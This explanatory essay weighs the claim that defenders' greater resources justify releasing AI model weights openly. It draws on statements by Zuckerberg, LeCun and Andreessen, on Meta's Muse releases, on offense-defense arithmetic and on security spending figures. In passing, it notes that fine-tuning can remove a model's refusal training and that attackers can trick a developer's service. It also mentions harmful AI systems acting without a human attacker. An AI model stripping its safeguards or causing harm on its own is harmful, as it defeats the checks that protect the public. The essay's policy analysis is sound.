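# The argument that good actors outnumber and outspend bad actors, as a case for releasing AI models openly

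## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The resource argument is a case for letting anyone download powerful AI models. Its advocates say that people who would use the models to prevent harm have more staff, money and computing power than people who would use them to cause it, so the defenders will prevail even if both sides have the same models. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the argument in a letter of July 2024 and again, at much greater length, in an essay of August 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a blunter version in an interview in February 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a related argument in 2023.

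### Open weights and controlled access

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a large file of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over and over until the model's output is useful. The weights then determine how the model responds to any request. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker.

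Most leading companies keep the model file on their own servers and answer customers' requests over the internet. Billy Perrigo, the TIME journalist who interviewed LeCun, wrote in early 2024 that people could interact with OpenAI's and Google's models but could not meaningfully change their inner workings, whereas Meta gave its Llama models away. A developer that controls access can watch for suspicious patterns of requests, train the model to refuse dangerous ones, close an account, reserve the riskiest functions for customers whose identity it has checked, or withdraw the model. This control is partial, since users find ways around refusals and a thief can steal the file, but the developer can tighten it after something goes wrong.

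A company that releases a model's weights openly mostly can't control how others use it. An industry letter of July 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Modification matters most for safety. Further training on a small set of examples, called fine-tuning, costs a tiny fraction of the original training, and a hospital can use it to adapt a model to medical notes. But models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, and because that training is stored in the same weights, someone else can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals. When a model runs on private hardware, the company receives no record of its use, so it can't detect misuse or close the user's account. Nor can the company recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The letter's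 signatories all favor open release, but they acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

Advocates usually say "open source" where "open weights" would be more exact. In software, "open source" means that the human-readable code is public and the license lets anyone use and change it for any purpose. Many people deny that Meta's Llama models met that standard, as Nolan noted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). This dispute has little bearing on misuse, because a criminal who has the weights will ignore the license.

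The other terms come from security. An attacker is anyone who uses a model to do deliberate harm, whether a lone fraudster, a criminal group or a state. A defender is anyone who prevents, detects or repairs harm, from a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software to a national agency. In computing, much of the contest between them is over vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. Someone has to find the flaw, and someone has to write a patch, an update that removes it. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch, because any machine without it remains exposed.

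Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A person without the model still has search engines, textbooks and colleagues, so a model that answers hard questions about viruses may add little to a virologist's abilities but a lot to a student's. Defenders get uplift too, and the resource argument depends partly on their getting enough.

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If offsetting each dollar of attack took three dollars of defense, for example, defenders with twice the attackers' budget would fall short, while defenders with ten times the budget would have money left over. People who make the resource argument talk mostly about the size of the two budgets. Budget size doesn't determine how much defense is needed per dollar of attack, and there is no reason to expect that amount to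 be the same for software as for disease.

### The early statements, 2023 and 2024

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. At the time, Sam Altman of OpenAI was recommending licenses for AI systems beyond a certain capability, as Fortune (2023) reported. Andreessen dismissed four of five common fears about AI but accepted the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things.

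He then argued that banning AI would not solve the problem. AI is "math and code", he wrote, which anyone can learn from free courses, and good open-source implementations were already multiplying, so a government would have to watch every computer in the world to stop its spread. He proposed relying on the law and using AI for defense. Hacking the Pentagon and building a bioweapon are already crimes, he said, and legislators can outlaw new misuses as they appear. The capabilities that make AI dangerous also serve "the good guys whose job it is to prevent bad things from happening". He wanted major efforts to use AI for cyberdefense, biological defense and the pursuit of terrorists, and in his closing list he asked governments and companies to "maximize society's defensive capabilities".

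Andreessen claimed less than the resource argument does, since he did not compare budgets or head counts in the passage. He argued that the tool is symmetrical, which alone gives no reason to expect one side to win. He relied on effort to give defense the advantage, and thought there was "no question" that the world would become much safer if the brainpower then going into attempts to ban AI went into defense. His one worked example is also an odd choice. He proposed countering faked videos with cryptographic signatures, which people could use to prove that a recording is genuine. That may be a good idea, but it is ordinary cryptography and needs no AI. Because he was arguing against a ban, he did not have to explain why a defender should prefer open weights to a model on a developer's server.

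LeCun made his version of the argument in a conversation with Perrigo about whether AI might try to dominate people. He said that engineers would not build such a drive into their systems. Perrigo asked what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate did. "Then, again, it's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun answered, and he predicted that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, much as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere.

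LeCun's answer depends on the good AI being smarter, but if everyone downloads the same model, the good AI and the bad AI are equally smart. The advantage then has to come from more copies, better preparation, or a superior model that someone has kept back, and LeCun did not say which.

LeCun's main argument for openness was an analogy with free speech, not a claim about safety. As the journalist Robert Wright (2024) described it in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, LeCun argued that people will get more and more of their information through AI systems, so a handful of companies on the American west coast should not control those systems. Wright thought this a strong argument but complained that LeCun misdescribed his opponents when he said that they feared only a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine. Plenty of them worry about a person who uses AI to engineer a pathogen, crash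 the financial system or blind a superpower's satellites. Wright also mentioned people who mean no harm but are careless. Comparing good actors with bad ones does not address the harm careless people might do, because they count as good actors.

Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024 was the first of these statements to put resources at the center. In a passage TIME quoted, he argued that "large-scale actors" such as companies and governments would use their own AI to police "less sophisticated actors" who misuse open systems. He said governments and institutions with more compute would be able to "check bad actors with less compute" as long as everyone has access to "similar generations of models", which he said open source promotes.

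Compute, or computing power, still matters when two sides have the same model. A side with ten times the hardware can run ten times as many copies at once, let each copy work ten times longer on a problem, or generate many solutions and keep the best. In the letter's reasoning, open release gives everyone roughly the same model, so the outcome depends on how much compute each side can use. Governments and large institutions have more compute than criminals do, so they can hold the criminals in check. On this view, openness itself contributes to safety because it prevents a malicious group from being the only one with a strong model.

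Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME in reply that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He said authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Llama to keep themselves in power. Zuckerberg's letter sorts actors by size, but its conclusion depends on their intentions. The larger actor has the better intentions when a government is defending against a fraudster, but the attacker can also be a government with its own data centers.

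### Caution, closure and return, 2025 and 2026

Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. On a podcast in 2024, as Nolan recalled, he said that a significant change in what AI can do might make open release unsafe. He moved closer to that exception in a July 2025 post on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. He wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He did not explain why the defenders' greater compute, which he had considered sufficient a year earlier, might no longer be enough.

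In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with Llama, though Zuckerberg wrote the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Safety alone does not explain the decision to keep the model closed. Llama had received a mediocre response, and critics had alleged that the training data for its last version contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, the switch worried developers who had built projects on the open models.

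The industry letter followed on July 24, 2026. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3 a week earlier, an open-weight model that it said rivaled the best American systems, and that policymakers in Washington had begun discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI. The first 25 signatories included Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, later counted 235, including OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position.

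Most of the Nvidia letter is about cost, competition and American leadership. Its passage on misuse makes a more modest claim than Zuckerberg had made two years before. It says attackers will use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. It adds that open models allow many teams to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure that someone can breach or misuse. The letter argues that defenders would be worse off without good models, but it doesn't claim that they will win because they are richer. This argument is easier to support but proves less, because a defender can need a model without needing everyone else to have it.

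Zuckerberg went much further on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay sets out a general theory of how to live with superintelligence, based on balance of power. He argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, so the danger is that one party will have a capability the others lack. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, he writes, it would "help harden and update every system".

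Zuckerberg makes the resource argument in the section on misuse. In a free society, he says, people have tools that can do harm, but law enforcement and the military have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, defenders will also have more compute, so they will get "significantly more intelligence" out of a model than an attacker who runs the same one, and he adds that the defenders' models will sometimes be better too. His general rule is that society ensures that defenders always have the greater power and resources, which is closer to a duty than a prediction. In 2024 the argument treated the defenders' advantage as a fact to rely on, but in 2026 it treats that advantage as at least partly something society has to maintain, so it depends on whether society does so.

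The essay also changes the assumption about models. The 2024 letter assumed that both sides would have similar models and relied on defenders having more compute. The essay keeps that reasoning and adds that defenders will sometimes have better models. But a defender can have a better model than an attacker only if somebody has withheld that model from general release, for a few months or for good, so the added claim depends on closed development. Zuckerberg accepts something like this when he writes that the United States government should have early knowledge of new systems and "potentially some period of advantage" in using them. He does not say how long that period would be.

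He is also more careful about timing than his summary sentences suggest. He expects wide use of strong cybersecurity models to make systems more secure "over time", and says this will be definitively true once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure, which nobody can do today. For the near term, he asks frontier companies to commit engineers to helping the government harden critical infrastructure. He treats biological and chemical threats separately, putting more weight on controlling physical materials and developing cures faster. He answers those who would restrict what individuals can do by pointing to the "long tail of systems", the enormous number of small or neglected installations that no large defender looks after and only their own users could secure.

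Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg describes a case where having more hardware is not enough to stay ahead. He writes that an AI system that improves itself might get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. He raises this as a worry about AI companies and self-directed AI, and his answer is that the companies committed to empowering people should build enough compute to keep up while devoting most of it to people's own goals. The same arithmetic applies to any contest. A party with a fiftieth of its rival's hardware but a hundred times the efficiency has twice its rival's effective compute. When both sides run the same model, their efficiency is roughly equal, so the outcome depends on hardware. This is why the phrase about similar generations of models mattered so much in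 2024, and why a claim about compute is not very informative when the models differ widely.

Meta resumed open releases on the day of the essay, when it published Muse Glimmer, a lightweight model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive license. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Zuckerberg also said developers would get a way to use the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released that model's weights on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the model promised in August.

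Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. A small criminal group could therefore run a single copy, but running the model at scale takes far more hardware and expertise, as CNA pointed out in *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Zuckerberg's compute claim relies on this difference between running one copy and running thousands. Meta also says that it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be open, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. The training protects against casual misuse, but a determined user can try to undo it, as with any behavior stored in the weights.

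Three days earlier, Meta had announced a more capable pair of models in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), and it offered Muse Wonder only through its own products and servers. Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, then said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Bloomberg, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). So at the end of 2026, Meta releases a strong model openly and keeps the weights of a stronger one private. This is closer to the 2026 essay, in which defenders sometimes have better models, than to the 2024 letter, in which everyone has similar ones.

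The October release of Muse Spark Open may have changed little for attackers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls it the strongest American open model by quite some margin but places it behind Chinese models that had been available for months, so anyone looking for the most capable open weights could already get them elsewhere. The frontier lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, therefore depends on Chinese companies at least as much as on Meta.

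Both sides of the dispute have money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Nvidia sells more chips as open models spread. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. That is less true now that Meta sells access to Muse. As Shepard notes, OpenAI and other developers of closed models recover the cost of building them by selling access, and would lose sales to a free model of similar quality.

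### Five claims that travel together

Advocates slide between at least five claims about why defenders will prevail, often within a paragraph. They rest on different facts.

| Version | The claim | Who has made it |
|---|---|---|
| More people | Many honest users will find and fix flaws faster than a few attackers can exploit them | The signatories of the Nvidia letter; Zuckerberg in 2026 |
| More compute | With similar models, the side with more computing power gets more out of them | Zuckerberg in 2024 and 2026 |
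| Better models | Defenders will have more capable models than attackers | LeCun in 2024; Zuckerberg in 2026, "in some cases" |
| AI that polices AI | Well-behaved AI systems will stop badly behaved ones | LeCun in 2024; Zuckerberg in 2026 |
| Universal hardening | Everyone will use AI to repair their own systems, so that attackers find few openings | Zuckerberg in 2026 |

The first two sound alike, but a group can have one without the other. Volunteers who maintain free software are numerous and have almost no compute. An intelligence agency has a great deal of compute and comparatively few people, and its hardware helps protect a dentist's unpatched computer only if someone turns the agency's findings into a fix and the dentist installs it. Adding up the staff and data centers of every well-meaning organization would show how much defense is possible, but not how much of it reaches the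 computers under attack.

The claim that good actors have more compute and the claim that they have better models support opposing policies. Someone who relies on the compute claim in its 2024 form wants everyone to have similar models, so that the side with more hardware wins. Someone who relies on better models wants good actors to stay ahead of bad ones, and that lead shrinks slightly every time a company releases a stronger open model. Zuckerberg uses both claims in one sentence of the 2026 essay. They are compatible if companies release models openly only after defenders have had better ones for a while, but that would mean delaying individuals' access to new models, which he argues against in the same essay.

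Only the version of the argument in which AI polices AI covers systems that do harm without a human attacker. Besides being capable, a defender's AI has to be monitoring the right network when the harmful AI acts, and it needs permission to intervene there. LeCun compares such AI to police, but a model on a stranger's laptop lacks the assigned area and legal powers that police have, however capable it is.

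Unlike the other claims, universal hardening does not strictly require good actors to have more of anything. Installing a patch removes a flaw for rich and poor attackers alike, and if defenders removed every serious flaw, even an attacker with large amounts of compute would have nothing left to exploit. The claim does require that repairs reach nearly every system, including neglected ones, and that the target be something people can repair with an update. Figures for how quickly owners install patches are therefore directly relevant, while evidence about budgets and head counts is hardly relevant. The patching figures are in turn of little use for judging whether governments have more compute than criminals.

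## What has to be true for the conclusion to follow?

Nobody can get from "defenders are richer" to "release the weights" in one step. Someone who makes the resource argument needs six premises:

1. Defenders have more people, money and computing power than attackers.
2. Those resources reach the places that attackers choose.
3. The model helps defense at least as much as it helps attack.
4. Defenders put the model to use in time.
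5. The attacks that still succeed do harm that society can bear.
6. Open release gives defenders something that controlled access would not.

If all six premises hold, open release makes people safer than controlled access would. If only the first five hold, the world would cope with open release, but it might cope better if the developer kept the weights private. The size of each surplus or shortfall also matters, because a large surplus on one premise can make up for a shortfall on another. For example, defenders with an enormous budget can tolerate a tool that helps attackers somewhat more than it helps defenders.

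### What the advocates state and what they leave out

Advocates say outright that good actors have more resources, as Zuckerberg did in 2024 and 2026, but they say much less about whether those resources would reach everyone who needs protection. The 2024 passage that TIME quoted does not explain how a government's compute would protect a particular clinic or water plant. The 2026 essay's plans for the long tail and for critical infrastructure are a partial answer, but they are proposals that still have to be carried out.

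Advocates usually state that both sides will have the same tool and leave the reader to infer that it will be equally useful to both. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes Andreessen comparing AI to fire and rocks, which people can use for good or ill. But a tool can have both uses and be much better suited to one of them. For example, locksmiths and burglars both use lockpicks, but giving every household a set would not make homes harder to burgle.

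Zuckerberg's 2024 passage has no timetable for adoption. In the essay Meta published in August 2026, he asks AI companies to give the government "intermediate training checkpoints" (copies of a new model saved before its training is finished) so that engineers can start finding and patching flaws early. He would have little reason to ask for this if he were confident that defenders would be ready anyway.

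People who make this argument almost never state the premise about bearable harm outright. Zuckerberg comes closest when he discusses biological and chemical weapons. He says bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Waiting for such examples is sensible only if the first ones are small rather than disastrous. An open release also limits how far anyone can adjust afterwards, because nobody can recall the weights.

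Advocates tend to compare open release with something other than controlled access. In his 2024 letter, quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source AI*, Zuckerberg says the starting point should be whether a model can facilitate more harm than information anyone can quickly find through Google. That is a reasonable baseline for measuring uplift, but it compares an open model with no model at all. His 2026 thought experiment about hacking, in which either one person or everybody has a superintelligence, leaves out the case in which hospitals, software maintainers and security agencies all have the model under controlled access. The signatories of the Nvidia letter do more to make this comparison, since they name some advantages of holding the weights, such as less dependence on a few suppliers.

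### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much the neglected premises matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an attacker puts effort A into breaking into a target, and defenders have put effort D into protecting it. Let the chance that the attack succeeds be

A / (A + D).

Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. If the defenders put in 100 units and the attacker puts in 1, the attack succeeds with probability 1/101, or about 1%.

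Now a company releases a model that makes everyone ten times as effective. The attacker's effort counts as 10 and the defenders' as 1,000, so the chance is 10/1,010, which is still about 1%. The defenders' hundredfold advantage kept the risk low before the release, but it gives no reason to expect the release to lower it. As long as the chance is small, the release multiplies it by the attacker's gain divided by the defenders' gain, and the original budgets hardly affect that ratio. If the defenders had started with a thousandfold advantage, the risk would have been 0.1% both before and after the release.

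Defenders may also be slow to adopt the model. Suppose only a fifth of the defensive effort gets the tenfold gain. That fifth now counts as 200 units and the rest still counts as 80, for a total of 280. The defenders have 28 times the effective effort of an attacker with 10 units, but the risk has more than tripled, to 10/290, or 3.4%. If the other defenders still didn't adopt the model, it would have to make the fast adopters 46 times as effective, and the attacker only ten times as effective, to bring the risk back to 1%.

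Dispersing the defenders' resources does far more damage. If, before the model is available, their 100 units are spread evenly over 1,000 targets, each responsible for its own defence, every target has a tenth of a unit. An attacker who brings 1 unit to one of them succeeds with probability 1/1.1, or 91%. The defenders as a group still outspend him by a hundred to one, but he only has to beat the tenth of a unit at the target he chose.

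Shared defense can undo most of this. Suppose the defenders put half their effort, 50 units, into software that all 1,000 targets use. Those 50 units protect every target, and the other 50 add a twentieth of a unit to each. The attacker's chance falls to 1/51.05, or about 2%. Slow adoption then matters less too. If the attacker and the shared half of the defense both become ten times as effective, while the 1,000 owners never use the model, the chance stays at about 2%. So a few teams in the right places could make up for many owners who do nothing, which helps the resource argument. But a shared fix protects only those who install it. An owner who never does has a twentieth of a unit, and the attacker gets in 95% of the time. How many owners are in that position depends on how quickly people install patches.

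### Does more compute decide the contest?

The example so far leaves out Zuckerberg's point about compute, because it gives both sides the same tenfold gain. He could fairly reply that the gain depends on hardware. A data center did little for defense before there was a model to run on it, so a release might make the side with the data centers twenty times as effective and a criminal with two desktop computers only ten times as effective. The chance of a successful attack would then fall from 1% to 0.5%. On this reading, release helps because it makes idle hardware useful for defense, and defenders have more hardware than attackers do.

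In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, a July 2024 post on his Substack, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone should assume that extra compute for running models will be decisive, and finds no answer in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter. He writes that Zuckerberg assumes giving everyone identical tools will favor defense "without any argument for why we should presume that". He also points out that Meta can protect its own social networks because it has better tools than the people who abuse them, so it is odd to conclude that defenders should make sure their opponents are equally well equipped. He adds that many kinds of misuse have no defender who, like Meta, can see the whole system and act on it.

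Mowshowitz thought that release was good for the world on balance, and he was more than 99% confident that the model was safe enough. But he objected to reasoning that would also justify releasing every later model.

His complaint about compute has a partial answer, at least for software. A side that can run more copies of a model can search more code. But extra copies don't help much with a task that has to wait for a person, such as testing a patch on a hospital's equipment.

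His complaint about giving up an advantage is harder to answer. If defenders become twenty times as effective and the attacker has no access to the model, the attacker's chance of success is 0.05%, a tenth of what it was with open release. Controlled access is never that tight, but even if the attacker becomes three times as effective by tricking the developer's service, the chance is only 0.15%. To do as well, open release would have to more than triple the defenders' total effectiveness compared with what they could achieve through the same service. In practice, the sixth premise requires an increase of that size. That could happen if large numbers of defenders can't or won't use a developer's servers, but it doesn't follow from the defenders' wealth.

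### Many attempts

All of this concerns a single attempt. If 1,000 attackers with 1 unit each attack 1,000 different targets, and each target has its own 100 units of defense, defenders outspend attackers by a hundred to one, both in total and at every target. That is about as favorable as the resource premise could be. Each attack has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, about ten will succeed, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996%.

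A resource advantage that is ample against fraud can be far too small against a catastrophic attack, because defenders can tolerate fewer successes. A bank can absorb ten stolen card numbers in a thousand attempts. If each success were an epidemic, even one would be too many. To keep the chance of any success in a thousand attempts down to 1%, defenders would have to cut the odds of each attempt to about one in 100,000. In this formula, that takes roughly 100,000 units of defense per target instead of 100.

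AI can also change the number of attempts. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled people to attack them, and that many poorly defended firms have escaped so far because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time. An AI that does the skilled work makes it profitable to attack them. If they are right, the share of attacks that succeed today is a poor guide to how many will succeed once attacks are easier to attempt.

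Attempts are rarely independent in practice. When targets use the same software, one fix can stop all 1,000 attackers, but one undiscovered flaw can let them all in.

The formula is crude in other ways. It measures hacking and patching in the same units, though nobody knows how many hours of patching offset an hour of hacking. It leaves out law enforcement, which can deter attackers or arrest them after a first attempt. It treats success as all or nothing, although many real intrusions get partway before someone notices. And because the result depends only on the ratio of A to D, increasing both by the same proportion never changes it. This follows from the choice of formula and is probably wrong for software.

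### Why growth on both sides can favor attackers first

The offense-defense balance can shift when both sides increase their spending by the same factor. If $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, $6 million may be more or less than is needed to overcome $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles its cost but far more than doubles its value.

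They apply the same idea to software. Their calculation concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. Suppose a system contains N flaws. Attackers search and find A of them at random. Defenders search separately, find D of them at random, and fix those. The share of all flaws that the defenders have missed is (N − D)/N, so the number of flaws that attackers have found and can still use is, on average,

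A × (N − D)/N.

This holds until one side has found everything, after which further searching adds nothing.

The table applies their formula to invented numbers. The system has 10,000 flaws, and defenders always find a hundred times as many as attackers do. Both sides have better tools in each successive row.

| Flaws defenders find | Flaws attackers find | Share defenders miss | Flaws attackers can use |
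|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Between the first row and the second, both sides become ten times better at finding flaws, and the number of flaws attackers can use rises from one to nine. When each side has examined only a little of the system, their searches seldom overlap, so the defenders have missed almost every new flaw an attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. It continues until the defenders have found half of all the flaws. After that, the number of flaws the defenders haven't found shrinks faster than the attackers' finds grow, so further improvement on both sides helps the defenders. Once the defenders have found every flaw, attackers can use none of their hundred discoveries. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this late stage defensive saturation.

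A bigger resource advantage makes the middle of the table less dangerous but doesn't remove the danger. If defenders found a thousand times as many flaws as attackers, attackers would have 2.5 usable flaws at the worst point instead of 25, and that point would still come when defenders had found half of all the flaws. Until then, defenders could lose ground each time everyone's tools improved, even while staying far ahead.

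Defenders win in the end only if they can cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point is enough to stop an attack there. These conditions don't hold everywhere, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets them. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, one missile out of 4 gets past, or a hundred out of 400, even though the ship fires two interceptors at each missile in both cases. Adding interceptors doesn't eventually stop every missile, because they get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left it to others to analyze attacks with pathogens and attacks that trick people into giving up passwords, so their result for software flaws is no evidence that defenders eventually win against those.

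One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's findings supports the argument when both sides use similar models. The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but highly optimized tools might lead both sides to the same flaws. This would favor defenders, since a flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker. In the extreme case, both sides run one program that always finds flaws in the same order, so whichever side runs it longer finds everything the other does. More compute would then make defenders safer, much as Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 letter, provided they ran the program before the attackers did. But such complete overlap can't be assumed. Among human researchers, the overlap seems to have been small. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that when a defender finds a flaw, attackers are unlikely to have found it too, and say that the most sophisticated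 analysis available to them supported him without settling the matter. They judged the short-term effect of automated tools to be ambiguous.

Their calculation also favors defenders. It counts everyone with an interest in fixing the software as a single defender, so a flaw that anyone finds is immediately fixed for everyone. It also assumes that no new flaws appear during the period it covers. Murphy and Stone object to applying such results to what they call trailing-edge organizations, firms with old software and few security staff. They say the reasoning assumes that defenders feel the risk and can respond in time, whereas a firm that doesn't respond will keep losing. They add that new features and even bug fixes introduce flaws, and they quote Andrew Lohn's forecast that AI will produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend". If programmers use AI to write code faster than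 defenders use it to check code, the total number of flaws keeps rising and the halfway point moves further away.

Zuckerberg's claim that universal "cybersecurity superintelligence" would harden every system describes the bottom row of the table, and he may well be right about that row. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that if tools ever let defenders find most of the flaws in their systems, faster than new ones appear, the situation would seem to "decisively favor defense". But a company deciding whether to release a model today is deciding about some higher row, and nobody knows which one. Even if the bottom row is safe, the next step down the table could raise or lower the risk.

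An advocate can reply that the dangerous stretch is unavoidable and that releasing strong tools quickly gets everyone through it sooner. This reply has some merit, but the two sides don't have to get better tools at the same time, as they do in the table. If defenders got them first and found 5,000 flaws while attackers had still found only 10, the attackers would have 5 usable flaws instead of 25. Zuckerberg's proposal to give the government unfinished models would let some defenders start before anyone else.

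### Has technology often changed the balance?

Some people think this theorizing gives too much weight to the balance, because in practice it has hardly ever moved. Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and neither hackers nor defenders have won. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any visible rise in biological attacks. War deaths per capita have fluctuated since 1400 with little long-run trend, although armies went from swords to bombers. On this view, anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

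One suggested explanation for the stability is that attackers usually have to defend themselves too. An invader has to hold the land he takes, and a hacker has to protect his own machines, so a technology that makes attack easier also leaves attackers more exposed.

War deaths are a poor measure of the balance, though. They depend on how often governments fight and for how long, and a government that sees conquest becoming easier may arm itself, find allies or avoid the war, so the balance can shift a great deal without changing the death rate. Historians can also point to technologies that did shift it, such as cannon, which made castles much less useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of machine guns and barbed wire, which strengthened defense so much that European powers failed to foresee the trench warfare of 1914. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*,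 by Glaser and Kaufmann, sets out to answer an old complaint among scholars that nobody can measure the balance at all. If that complaint is correct, nobody can show that the balance has been stable.

The idea that attackers have to defend themselves also applies much better to governments than to individuals. A man who wants to kill as many people as possible may have nothing he cares to protect. Explosives and rapid-fire guns greatly increased the number of people one man could kill in a few minutes, whatever they did to the balance between armies. Zuckerberg's 2024 passage is about such "less sophisticated actors", so the history of wars between states is only loosely relevant to it.

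Speed is another reason for caution, because faster tools can favor attackers even if they improve equally on both sides. Suppose the tools for attack and defense both become ten times faster, but some step in defense still needs a committee to meet or a technician to visit. That delay mattered little when attackers took months, but it matters more when they take days.

The historical argument still has some force. Many people have predicted that cheaper technology would give attackers a decisive advantage, and most of those predictions have failed, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of collapse. But a stable balance, as in the worked example where both sides gain tenfold and the risk stays at 1%, would mean only that open release does little damage. Zuckerberg makes the stronger claim that it will make systems more secure. Throughout that history, governments also controlled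 explosives, dangerous pathogens and nuclear material, and those controls may be part of the reason so little changed.

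## Do defenders have more people, money and computing power than attackers?

Defenders almost certainly have more money than the people who break into computers for profit, probably tens of times as much. The estimate is rough because attackers publish no accounts, though market statistics do include security companies' sales. The advantage is much less clear in fraud, in contests between governments, and at many of the targets attackers choose.

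### Money

The research company Gartner (2025) forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, up from $193 billion the year before. Its September 2026 forecast, which Software Strategies Blog summarizes, is $247.5 billion for 2026 and about $373 billion for 2030. These figures cover what customers pay for security software, equipment and services. They leave out the wages of companies' own security staff, but they include some spending that does nothing against today's attackers. For example, Gartner raised its forecast for firewall sales in 2027 because many installed firewalls can't run new encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers, so their owners have to replace them early.

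Attackers' income is the nearest thing they have to a budget. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more of them, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. It also counted more than $3.4 billion in stolen cryptocurrency that year, according to Garcia (2025), *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*. The two amounts add up to about $4.2 billion, so defenders spent roughly 50 times what these attackers took in.

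A gang that lives on its takings can't spend more than it earns for long, and it presumably spends less, because its members keep a good part for themselves. That would make the real ratio higher than 50. But the $4.2 billion excludes criminals who sell stolen data, untraced payments, and government spies, who don't have to earn anything. Including them would lower the ratio.

Victims' losses are a poor guide to attackers' resources. Murphy and Stone describe the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in economic losses. The attackers received about $250,000 in ransom, so using the losses to estimate their income would overstate it by a factor of about 16,000.

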